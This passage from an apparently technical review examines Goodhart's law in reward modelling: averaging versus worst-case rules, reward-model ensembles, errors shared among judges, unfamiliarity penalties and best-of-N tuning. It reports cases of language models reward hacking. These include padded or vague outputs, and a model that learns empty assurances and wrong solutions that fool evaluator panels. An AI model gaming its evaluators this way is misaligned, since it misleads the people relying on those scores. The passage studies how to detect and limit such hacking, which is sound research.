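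Demski mentions one alternative, multiplying the scores instead of adding them, with each score raised to the power of its weight. This would never sacrifice a candidate completely. Pure drill then gets 0, because one of its scores is 0, and balanced teaching gets 0.54. But the method protects a candidate with a small weight against little more than total loss. If the ability to explain had a weight of 1% and pure drill scored 0.01 on it rather than 0, the product would be 0.95 and drill would win again.

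### Knowing only that the proxy will fail

Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) asks how much an agent gains from knowing only that Goodhart's law exists. Uncertainty about the goal changes what the agent does only if that uncertainty is lopsided. If the proxy error is as likely to be positive as negative for every policy, it averages out to zero and the agent maximizes the proxy as before.

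But people who invoke Goodhart's law usually believe something stronger, that maximizing the proxy leaves them worse off than some default. Armstrong's example is a factory that counts straight pieces of metal as nails. This belief rules out every error function under which the maximizing policy is at least as good as the default. The remaining error functions have a nonzero average, so the agent adjusts its proxy instead of maximizing the original.

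One comment on the essay objects that the adjustment may not extend beyond the particular policy the agent learns is bad, so the agent may find a different policy with an equally inflated score. Whether it does depends on how strongly the policies' errors are correlated. Suppose the best-scoring policy beats the default by 10 points, and its error relative to the default is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Once the agent learns that this policy is worse than the default, its expected error rises to about 15 points, and the agent drops it. Suppose a second policy beats the default by 9.9 points and its error has the same distribution. If the two errors are independent, the second policy keeps its full score and the agent picks it. The agent returns to the default only if the correlation between the errors is above about 0.65.

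A general warning helps to the extent that the prior correlates the errors of different plans. Armstrong answers that designers know more than the warning contains. That is often true, but the correlation is again a claim about unfamiliar plans.

### Can an average contain its own caution?

Some designers would rather have the agent maximize the worst score across the candidate functions than the average. Armstrong argues against this in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). He argues that anyone who prefers the minimum should have a reason to think it works better. If they do, they can build that reason into the weights and shapes of the candidate functions. Maximizing the average will then avoid the same danger while still weighing it against other considerations.

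His model has three kinds of variable. Some are good in proportion to their amount, some are necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, and some, such as suffering, become disastrous past a certain point. The agent doesn't know which of the listed variables belong to each kind. If one in ten of the supposedly necessary variables is really necessary, letting one fail removes all value under a tenth of the candidate functions, so the average falls by about a tenth. Under the minimum, the same failure counts as if the variable were certainly necessary. Even if there were a trillion trillion such variables and only one mattered, an agent using the minimum would refuse to let any of them fail. If one had already failed, the agent would give up any amount of ordinary value for a minute chance of restoring it.

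Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give a formula that has both rules as limits. For an uncertain reward r, the cautious score is

−β × log(average of e^(−r/β)).

This score approaches the ordinary average as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. The formula comes from a game in which an adversary may change the probabilities of the possible rewards but is penalized more the further it moves them. Suppose the district gives its second hypothesis a weight of only 10%. The eight-hour plan then has an average of 85, above the 70 of the three-hour plan, but its cautious score drops below 70 once β is less than about 15 marks. Hahami and colleagues say that the score is only as informative as the distribution behind it. For example, if the second hypothesis had a weight of zero, the score would be 90 for every β, because the adversary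 can only reweight possibilities that the prior already contains.

A worst-case rule can nevertheless require less of the prior than an average does. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare averaging to a committee vote in which one unknown member has the correct theory, and the vote goes wrong if that member is in the minority. Their rule keeps each theory that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. It then uses the highest risk of harm that any of the kept theories predicts. They prove that if α is below δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule never drops the true theory.

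The true theory therefore needs only some weight, not a majority, but the designers must guess how much it has. If it starts with 1% of the weight and they accept a 5% chance of excluding it, α must be below 0.0005, which lets in many alarming theories. In tests on a simulated slot machine that exploded when a payout was too high, a very small α made the agent reject almost every action. With a moderate α, the rule did about as well as averaging.

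A comment on Armstrong's 2021 essay describes a situation in which Armstrong seems to need worst-case reasoning after all. A driver has to get from A to B, and an opponent who knows how the driver thinks has laid landmines on the routes. Suppose there are two routes and one mine. If the driver takes the mined route, the mine goes off with probability 0.9 on the northern route and 0.6 on the southern one. A driver who considers both positions equally likely takes the southern route and expects a risk of 0.3. An opponent who foresees this puts the mine there, and the risk is 0.6. The driver does better by choosing at random and taking the northern route with probability 0.4, which makes the risk 0.36 wherever the mine is.

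Armstrong's argument can account for part of this. The driver can include the opponent's reasoning in the prior, which then puts the mine on the northern route with probability 0.4. Both routes now have an expected risk of 0.36, so expected utility gives no reason to randomize between them. A driver who always takes the same route is again easy to exploit. Demski had made the related point that adversarial cases seem to call for randomization, and that quantilizers, which choose partly at random, allow more optimization as certainty about the goal increases.

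### A broad prior that may be wrong

Armstrong concedes in the 2021 essay that Goodhart's law remains a problem whenever the list lacks a key variable. If an AI's goal includes only world GDP and human survival, no function of those two variables will give weight to whether people are happy. Putting a variable in the wrong category, such as treating something necessary as merely good, does similar damage. But getting the number of important variables wrong usually does little harm, because it only rescales parts of the average.

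These concessions show that a broad prior tolerates some errors well. The argument about one half is much weaker if designers have good grounds for including steep losses, and the objection about mixtures depends on how hard the agent searches. But Armstrong's replies don't remove the need for the prior to include the right possibilities, with a shape that makes their losses count. One commenter on Demski's essay proposes a weaker requirement than realizability, that for every plan the true preferences would veto, at least one candidate would veto it too. A worst-case rule could use that veto, but an average could not, because the other candidates may outvote the one that objects.

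The *AISC team report* (2023), from a small team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, reaches a similar position. Maximizing expected utility is the best policy for its ideal agent, whose beliefs capture everything its designers know. Away from the designers' data, however, a real agent depends heavily on prior information about how reliable the proxy is. That information would have to include, for instance, the boundaries past which the proxy might stop tracking true value.

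An agent with estimated beliefs maximizes an estimate of the ideal average, and that estimate is itself a proxy. The group calls this a second-level Goodhart's law. Its simulation resembles the 10,000-option pool in that the proxy is unreliable for some actions, and the highest scores mislead an agent whose beliefs don't allow for this. The group doubts that adding another layer of beliefs, about the error in the first layer, would help, since the estimate should already contain whatever the agent knows.

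Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, show that averaging can fail even when the prior is right. In their model, designers fix a reward for every outcome before a very capable agent learns how its environment works. The reward may be the exact average of the true reward given everything the designers have communicated. To do better than a chosen safety threshold, they must have communicated a number of bits that is at least

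(1 / highest attainability) × (divergence between the threshold and the baseline).

The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. The baseline is roughly what the agent would achieve by maximizing an unrelated reward. The divergence grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. Dividing by attainability is necessary because the first safe outcome on a list may be out of reach, so the reward has to identify many. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

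These quantities depend on the strong assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. The paper also considers a case where outcomes fall into known groups, with equal rewards within each group, and argues that the number of groups needed could be just as large. Neither case includes the kind of structure Armstrong wants to add, such as a general rule that losing something essential is bad wherever it happens.

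The theorem also depends on when the designers fix the reward. In the model, a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment does fairly well, because ordinary behaviour tends to lead to acceptable outcomes. Fixing the reward in advance leaves out this information, since the reward scores outcomes without regard to which policies lead to them. An agent that kept revising its beliefs about the reward could learn from the results of ordinary behaviour and ask its designers about the outcomes it was unsure of.

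## Reward-model ensembles whose members make the same mistake

Armstrong's method requires someone to list the candidate goals. Machine-learning researchers can get candidates more easily by training an ensemble, which is a group of reward models trained on the same human preferences. If the models score an answer differently, at least some of them must be wrong, so the spread of the scores can serve as an error model. Developers can compute that spread for any answer, including answers unlike the training data, but it reveals only the errors that differ between models.

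### From preferences to a penalty

The training data are comparisons in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and developers usually assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and an answer with a 2-point lead has an 88% probability. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the choices people made. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave the fit unchanged. This is a problem for an ensemble, because each model may settle on a different constant. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves it by adding a small term to the training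 objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

Human judgments are too expensive to collect for every answer an optimizer might produce, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labeled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy models, and its score counted as the true value. As optimization moves the language model away from its starting point, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score rises and then falls, which researchers call overoptimization. Larger proxies and more data reduce overoptimization but don't remove it. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the 2022 work left open exactly how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

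Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn an ensemble's scores into one reward: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. The table shows the results for three invented answers with λ = 0.5, assuming only the plain answer is good.

| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
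|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Off-topic | 7, 7, 7, 7, 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Padded | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Four models overrate the off-topic answer, so the mean ranks it above the plain one. The other two rules rank the plain answer higher because one low score is enough to pull the off-topic answer down. But all three rules rank the padded answer first.

### Where ensembles work

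Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers. In one version, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. With these noisy labels, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than those of single reward models. Averaging the members' scores still led to some overoptimization, but taking the minimum or penalizing variance did not. To prevent overoptimization in reinforcement learning, these last two methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which considerably reduced its performance.

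Ensembles can help even far from the data. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) simulated a world with two rooms, where agents earn the true reward by staying in the inside room. The agents that supplied the training data rarely visited the outside room, so the data barely constrained the learned reward there. Single neural networks often assigned a spuriously high reward to some spot outside, and many new agents trained on such a network earned almost no true reward. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the agent that had supplied its data. Averaging lowers a spurious peak if the other networks don't have one in the same place.

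### Five shared mistakes

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data to test whether it matters how the members of an ensemble come to differ. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. On ordinary held-out comparisons, the 25 were almost equally accurate. On comparisons of Reddit post summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

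Selection revealed differences between these models that the held-out comparisons had not. When two of the models each chose the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% of the time if they didn't.

This suggested that ensembles with different pretraining seeds would protect better, and they did. Eisenstein and colleagues took the summary that a reward model or ensemble ranked highest out of 64, and used a still larger reward model to compare it with a summary from the language model before optimization. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining seed, and 90% with an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores. With different pretraining seeds, using the minimum score instead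 gave 88.3%, and subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gave 89.5%, so these more cautious rules did no better than the mean here.

Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further, and the gains from using different pretraining seeds could be larger. In a dialogue task with the smallest reward models and a small penalty for moving away from the original model, the evaluator's average score was −0.35 for single models, 0.04 for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining seed, and 1.22 for ensembles whose members had different ones. Doubling the penalty raised the different-seed score to 1.75, so the extra optimization under the smaller penalty had done harm even with the best kind of ensemble.

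Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways the optimized outputs differed from both the original model's outputs and the preference data. They found five changes that ensembles with different pretraining seeds did not prevent.

In the dialogue task, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly 50% under the ensemble and under three of its five members. Lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. In the Reddit task, the summaries and the longest passage copied from the post both doubled in length. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but optimization took both far beyond what was typical of the data. The third task used reward models that check whether a news summary is consistent with its source. Under the ensemble and every member, the summaries quickly became shorter and vaguer, with fewer numbers, so they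 contained less that could be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to optimization, which can move outputs far from the boundary between good and bad answers, into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. Ensembles are informative near that boundary, where their members tend to differ because the training data influence them differently.

The school district can run into the same problem. Suppose it fits five straight lines that predict the oral mark from hours of practice, each to its own sample of forty ordinary plans. The hours in each sample are spread evenly from zero to three, and the marks have a scatter of 3 points. The standard deviation of the five predictions is about 0.5 at an hour and a half and about 3.6 at eight hours, so disagreement increases off-distribution. But all five lines predict a mark near 90 at eight hours, and under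 the second hypothesis the mark is 40. Subtracting half the variance still leaves the eight-hour plan at about 85, well ahead of the three-hour plan's 70.

Eisenstein and colleagues recommended work on methods that represent distance from the preference data directly, as a penalty on unfamiliar answers does.

### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a simple model of how an ensemble can agree and be wrong. Each answer is scored by J judges, which may be reward models or language models prompted to grade. Each judge's error is c + u, where c is the same for all judges and u is specific to that judge. Both vary from answer to answer and average zero, and c and the judges' u terms are all independent of one another.

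The error of the mean score is c plus the average of the J individual parts. Averaging divides the variance of the individual parts by J but leaves c untouched, so the error variance of the mean is

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Disagreement is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. Every score contains the answer's quality and c, so both cancel when we subtract the mean, and only the individual parts remain. The expected disagreement is

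(J − 1)/J × Var(u).

| Var(c) | Var(u) | Error variance of the mean of five judges | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The error variance is nearly eight times as large in the second row as in the first, but the disagreement is the same. In the third row, the judges disagree most, yet their mean is the most accurate. Adding more judges helps little in the second row, since even a thousand would leave an error variance of 9.

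The error variance limits how much a search can exploit the judges. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the errors have tails no thicker than a normal distribution's, best-of-N overrates its choice by at most √(2 × error variance × log N) on average. With 32 candidates, that limit is 2.9 points in the first row and 8.0 in the second. The chosen answer may be worse than the best candidate by up to twice that limit.

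Best-of-K only compares answers to the same prompt, so an error that raises all their scores equally doesn't affect which one it picks. *Wrong Together* (2026) finds a similar effect when language models simulate people from different countries. Shared errors account for 58% of the models' error variance, but 65% of that shared part is constant across countries and cancels in comparisons between them. Disagreement among the models predicts errors in these comparisons better than it predicts errors in absolute levels.

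Even when judges' errors are individual, their disagreement is useful only if the size of those errors varies between answers. If the individual errors are normal with the same variance for every answer, disagreement on an answer is statistically independent of the error in its mean score, and penalizing disagreement would only add noise to the ranking. Disagreement would be more useful in the 10,000-option pool. Suppose each score there were the mean of five judges' scores, with individual error variances of 5 for ordinary options and 45 for badly measured ones. The means would have the same error variances as before, 1 and 9, and the expected disagreement would be 4 for an ordinary option and 36 for a badly measured one. The ensemble would therefore provide much of the information that the pooled correction lacked. But if the 100 badly measured options instead had ordinary individual noise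 and a 3-point bias shared by all five judges, the expected disagreement on them would be the same as on ordinary options.

### What a distribution over rewards must get right

The variance penalty can look like a rule of thumb, but Hahami and colleagues derive it from their formula for a cautious score. For a normally distributed reward with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−r/β) is e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

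μ − σ²/(2β),

which is the third rule in the first table with λ = 1/(2β).

The derivation also shows that if the reward isn't normally distributed and β is small, the penalized score can fall below the lowest score any member gave, which no reweighting of the members could justify. Estimating the variance from only five members also gives a typical relative error of about 71%.

Above all, the distribution's variance has to follow the real uncertainty from one answer to the next. Hahami and colleagues note that training data gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label, which harms calibration, so they suggest keeping the annotators' confidence. Keeping it would not deal with shared error. In the second row of the table above, the spread of the judges' scores suggests a variance of about 1, while the error variance of their mean is 9.2. If the shared error had the same variance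 for every answer, the missing penalty would also be the same and the ranking wouldn't change. The omission matters when shared errors are larger for some answers, such as very long ones, because those answers are then penalized too little.

Researchers usually check calibration on comparisons people have labelled, rather than on the answers an optimizer picks. *RewardUQ* (2026) measures whether the probabilities and confidence bounds from several kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model match such labels. It finds that the model's size and starting point matter most, and that many earlier projects could have chosen a better starting point.

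### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can measure the shared error. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the judge's error, apart from a constant for the prompt. If a function h assigns each answer a number and averages zero over the candidates, then adding h to every answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score the same. The disagreement and the correlations between judges also stay the same, but the shared error changes.

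Suppose five reward models all score an answer 3 points above a typical candidate. The answer may be 3 points better, or it may be a typical answer with a feature that all five overrate. The scores are identical in both cases, as in the pairs of worlds that Everitt and colleagues construct. Adding reward models that might share the mistake doesn't help distinguish the two cases. An assumption about the structure of the errors could help, as could a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as a check against known answers.

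The outside measure also has errors. Suppose it equals true quality plus independent noise with variance τ². Subtracting it from each judge's score puts the same noise into every estimated error, so the noise can't be distinguished from an error the judges share. In the first row of the table, τ² = 1 would raise the estimated error variance from 1.2 to 2.2 and leave the disagreement at 0.8.

Two outside measures can solve this problem if their noise is independent. A researcher estimates each error with each measure, then takes the covariance of the two sets of estimates, which cancels the noise. In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, the true error variance was 0.625. One measure with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, and two such measures gave 0.623.

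Independence is hard to obtain. When Afrin and Shihab compared two outside reward models from different families, the rank correlation of their scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. An outside model can also share the judges' mistake, which would hide that mistake instead of exaggerating it. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this when a language model not trained on the ensembles' preference data revealed more reward hacking than their main evaluator, which was trained on that data. The gold models in earlier experiments may have a similar problem, since a weakness they shared with the proxy models would not count as an error.

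### What best-of-K tests found

Afrin and Shihab first measured error against a held-out reward model, using answers from two small language models. Going from one judge to four reduced the overrating of the answer chosen from 32 candidates by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other. The chosen answer's loss of quality relative to the best candidate fell by only 10% and 16%, so the ensembles improved the estimate of the answer's quality more than the choice itself. The four judges had about as much error as one and a half independent judges would. The comparison is rough because it used a single group of judges for most ensemble sizes and because the held-out model is an imperfect measure of quality.

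A second test used school mathematics problems with known answers, so the outside measure was exact. The language model solved only 3% of its attempts, and 44 of the 120 test questions had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. Selecting by the mean score of five judges gave a correct answer for 12 of those 44, against 9 for the single judge that had looked best beforehand. The minimum and the variance penalty each gave 13, but the difference from the mean is well within chance. Averaged over all the judges, five together chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than one alone (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points).

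Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn known answers into a guarantee. Their method estimates the error variance from pairs of candidate answers, adds a margin for sampling error, and computes how far a search could go wrong. With 80 pairs, the margin was so large that the guarantee ruled nothing out. They estimate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs.

### How far variety helps

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) give the strongest theoretical support for ensembles in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They consider a language model optimized against the average of n reward models, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. As n grows, the true reward it achieves approaches what it would achieve if optimized directly for the true reward, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem assumes that the reward models are independent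 draws from a distribution whose average equals the true reward for every answer, which rules out shared error. They leave systematic bias to future work.

Varied members make errors that are closer to independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to check labels for online shopping data, reports an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But if n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their mean is only as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* have an average correlation of 0.36, so they are equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, though the panel still does better than any single member. By the same measure, the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) are equivalent to 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items,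 whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

Using judges from different companies may not add much variety. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested a GPT, a Claude and a Grok model that were each about 92% accurate at picking the better of two answers, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Wrong labels in the benchmark may explain some of that correlation. If 3% of the labels were wrong, judges this accurate would show a correlation of about 0.3 even if their real mistakes were independent. This is the same noise problem as in Afrin and Shihab's analysis. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping labels at random hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges were wrong 37% of the time, so a few bad labels mattered much less.

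Adding five weaker models to a panel of six frontier models made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the added independence helps only if the new judges are also accurate enough. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the GPT, Claude and Grok models alone.

These correlations come from fixed sets of answers, and optimization may select for the errors that judges share. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on school mathematics problems by rewarding answers that an evaluator considered correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion. Averaging the judgments of evaluators from four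 model families made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the model found wrong solutions that most of the evaluators accepted.

Rentschler and Roberts got better results by returning to the single evaluator and including the true answer in 10% of its prompts. Accuracy then stayed stable throughout the long training, and it declined slightly when only 1% of the prompts included true answers. These answers could expose a shared mistake because they applied to whatever solutions the model was currently producing, including those it had learned to write to get high scores from the evaluator. Developers of systems without such answers have to accept the remaining risk. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking lists of items, trains its reward models on different parts of the data and subtracts a hundredth of the standard deviation of their scores from the mean. According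 to its description, this does not correct a bias that all the models share.

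## Penalizing unfamiliar answers in best-of-N selection

The five straight lines in the lesson-plan example all predicted a high oral mark for the eight-hour plan, so their disagreement was too small to warn the district. The plan's distance from the data would still be a warning, because no ordinary plan has more than three hours of practice a week. The district could subtract points from each plan's score in proportion to that distance. Liu and colleagues write the general correction as the score minus λ times a measure of uncertainty, where a larger λ makes the optimizer more cautious. The result is a lower confidence bound if the true value is unlikely to fall below it.

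Penalizing unfamiliar answers is the most direct way to inflate uncertainty off-distribution, but it requires a way to measure unfamiliarity for options more complicated than hours of practice. A standard reward model doesn't provide this because, as Hahami and colleagues point out, it outputs a single score for each answer, with no principled estimate of how uncertain that score is.

### Measuring unfamiliarity

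In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) derive a measure from the reward model's internal features, the intermediate numbers it computes when producing a score. Their method, called caution, has five steps.

1. A language model writes answers to a set of practice questions. These count as typical answers.
2. The reward model reads each answer, and the researchers record the features in its tenth layer.
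3. They train a second network, the predictor, to produce the same features from the same answers.
4. For each new candidate, they compute α, the squared distance between the predictor's output and the real features.
5. Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest value of the score minus λα.

The predictor was trained only on typical answers, so α should be small for them and larger for atypical ones. Training it requires no human labels or correct answers.

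The method reverses random network distillation, which encourages exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching situations where a predictor fails to match a fixed random network. Yu and colleagues also tried a random network as the target. With 512 candidates, its best accuracy across mixtures of score and penalty was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when the target was the reward model's features and 71.2% with no penalty.

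More accurate predictors made the penalty less useful. Two predictors with about half the training error of the simpler ones gave final accuracies of 78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the others. Yu and colleagues suggest that a very good predictor also matches the features of unfamiliar answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them. A useful α therefore depends on the predictor making larger errors on unfamiliar answers than on familiar ones.

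### Results with and without the reward model

Yu and colleagues tested caution with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on three sets of questions with known answers: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (difficult tasks outside mathematics). They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K practice questions. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

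| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevents most of the decline. It also raises accuracy above 79.3%, the highest the reward model alone reaches at any N, so drawing fewer candidates could not achieve the same result.

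Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer explained its steps at length but left out the marker required before the final number, and Yu and colleagues think this is probably why α was high. A simple program could have caught that omission.

On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model's score worked best. With only one candidate to choose from, all three methods have the same accuracy, which for BigBench-Hard is at most about 17%. Picking the most typical of 512 answers raised it to 22.1%, so typicality was a useful sign of correctness. Picking the highest-scoring answer lowered it to 1.7%, so almost all the top-scoring answers were wrong.

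The BigBench-Hard result is therefore poor evidence that α is a good error model for the reward model. A good error model would have given the top scores almost no weight on those questions, but the combined method gave them enough weight to halve the accuracy that the penalty achieved alone. Used alone, the penalty is a second proxy that measures typicality, and it happened to be better than the first. On GSM8K, however, the reward model's score did help, and the correct answers were needed to tell when to use it.

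### What the theorem assumes

Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty beats plain best-of-N in a simplified model, which they don't present as realistic. Each answer is a list of features with a joint normal distribution. The answers used to train the predictor vary in only some directions of the feature space, and the true value depends only on those directions. The reward model matches the true value in those directions but also adds or subtracts reward for features in the remaining ones. The predictor's error then approximates how far an answer extends in the remaining directions.

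The smallest version has two independent features, a and b, both standard normal. The true value is a, the proxy score is a + 2b, and α is the absolute value of b. The best of 512 candidates has a true value of 3.0 on average, and the table shows the average true value of the candidate selected at each λ.

| λ | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
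| Penalty alone | 0 |

A λ of 2 is just enough to cancel the false credit for b. By the theorem, once λ is this large, the loss compared with the best candidate stays below a fixed limit however many candidates there are. The limit is proportional to λ, so making λ larger than necessary weakens the guarantee. The loss from plain best-of-N grows without limit, in proportion to √(log N).

This result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the reward model is exactly right about every feature that varies among typical answers, so all its errors lie in directions that α measures. The second is that unfamiliar features have no effect on the true value. If each unit of b were instead worth 2 points, the proxy would be exact, and plain best-of-N would pick an answer worth 6.8 on average, compared with about 4.4 when λ is 2.

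The predictor's training answers all have b = 0, so they are equally consistent with high off-distribution scores being errors or real improvements. An error model has to establish which they are, among other things, but the theorem assumes that they are errors.

### How large the penalty must be

The same reasoning works without the linear model. Let V be an option's score and T its true value, so the proxy error is V − T and the penalized score is V − λα. Suppose λα is at least as large as the proxy error for every option that could win. Then

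V − λα ≤ T

for each of those options, so the winner is worth at least its own penalized score. Since it won, that score is at least as high as the penalized score of the best option. The best option's penalized score equals its true value minus the amount by which its penalty exceeds its proxy error. The optimizer therefore loses at most that excess.

To meet this condition, λ must be at least the highest ratio of proxy error to α among the options that could win. A badly overrated option that looks only slightly unfamiliar requires a very large λ. If an option has a positive proxy error and an α of zero, no λ is large enough.

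In the lesson-plan example, let α be the number of weekly practice hours beyond three. The written test overrates every plan by at least 2 points, which doesn't affect the ranking. Under the second hypothesis, the test overrates the eight-hour plan by a further 50 points. That plan has an α of 5, so a λ of 10 satisfies the condition. Under the first hypothesis, the test has no further error, so λ can be zero.

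The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The eight-hour plan has a penalized score of 92 − 5λ and the three-hour plan has 72, so any λ above 4 keeps the district at three hours. Staying at three hours gains 30 oral marks if the second hypothesis is true and loses 20 if the first is true. All forty plans in the data have an α of zero, so their penalized scores don't depend on λ and can't help the district choose it. For that, the district would need oral marks for plans with more than three hours, which it also needed to choose between the hypotheses.

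Once λ exceeds 4, its exact size no longer matters, because the district makes the same choice as it would under a rule against exceeding three hours. More generally, a very large λ keeps the optimizer near the data. Inflating uncertainty can therefore prevent disasters in unfamiliar regions, but it also rules out any good options there.

Yu and colleagues varied the penalty's weight in the combined score. On GSM8K with 512 candidates, accuracy was 72.5% at a weight of 0.2, 76.0% at 0.4, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. They conclude that the method doesn't need delicate tuning, which is fair for weights of 0.6 and above, but a designer who guessed 0.2 would have prevented hardly any of the decline. The paper gives the weight as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, and only 0.8 fits its main results.

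Each of those percentages is the share of selected answers that were correct, so the comparison used true values for exactly the options the optimizer picks. Yu and colleagues add that the best weight depends on the task and is larger where the reward model is less reliable. A designer who had no correct answers to check against would need to know that reliability in advance to choose the weight.

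### Selecting less strongly

Designers can also reduce the selection pressure without changing the scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) does this by tuning either the number of candidates or the inverse temperature β in a softer version of best-of-N, which picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). At β = 0 the pick is random, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the setting at which further selection stops raising the average true reward.

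The best setting depends on what happens at the very top of the ranking. Suppose an answer's true value equals its proxy rank, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, except that the top fraction δ of answers is worthless. The average true value of best-of-N is then

N/(N + 1) × (1 − δ)^(N + 1).

If δ is 1%, the best N is 9 or 10, which gives an average of 0.81, while 512 candidates give an average below 0.01. If δ is 0.1%, the best N is 31. Distinguishing these two cases requires true values for answers ranked between the top 0.1% and the top 1%.

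HedgeTune therefore needs a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. Khalaf and colleagues call this a limitation, but note that a stronger, more expensive reward model can sometimes supply the true scores. In one of their tests, the proxy misjudged only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more candidates, a well-chosen temperature gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N. In other tests, some trained reward models were misleading at every level of selection, and the best setting for those was not to select at all.

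Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that would make the search easier. They claim that for any bounded true reward, the average true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. That is too broad, though it holds if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy rank rises. As a counterexample, suppose answers are worth 1 if their proxy scores rank between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top thousandth, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.39 with two candidates, 0.03 with twenty-five, and 0.63 with a thousand. A search that stopped at the first peak would miss the higher values beyond it.

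### Errors on ordinary answers

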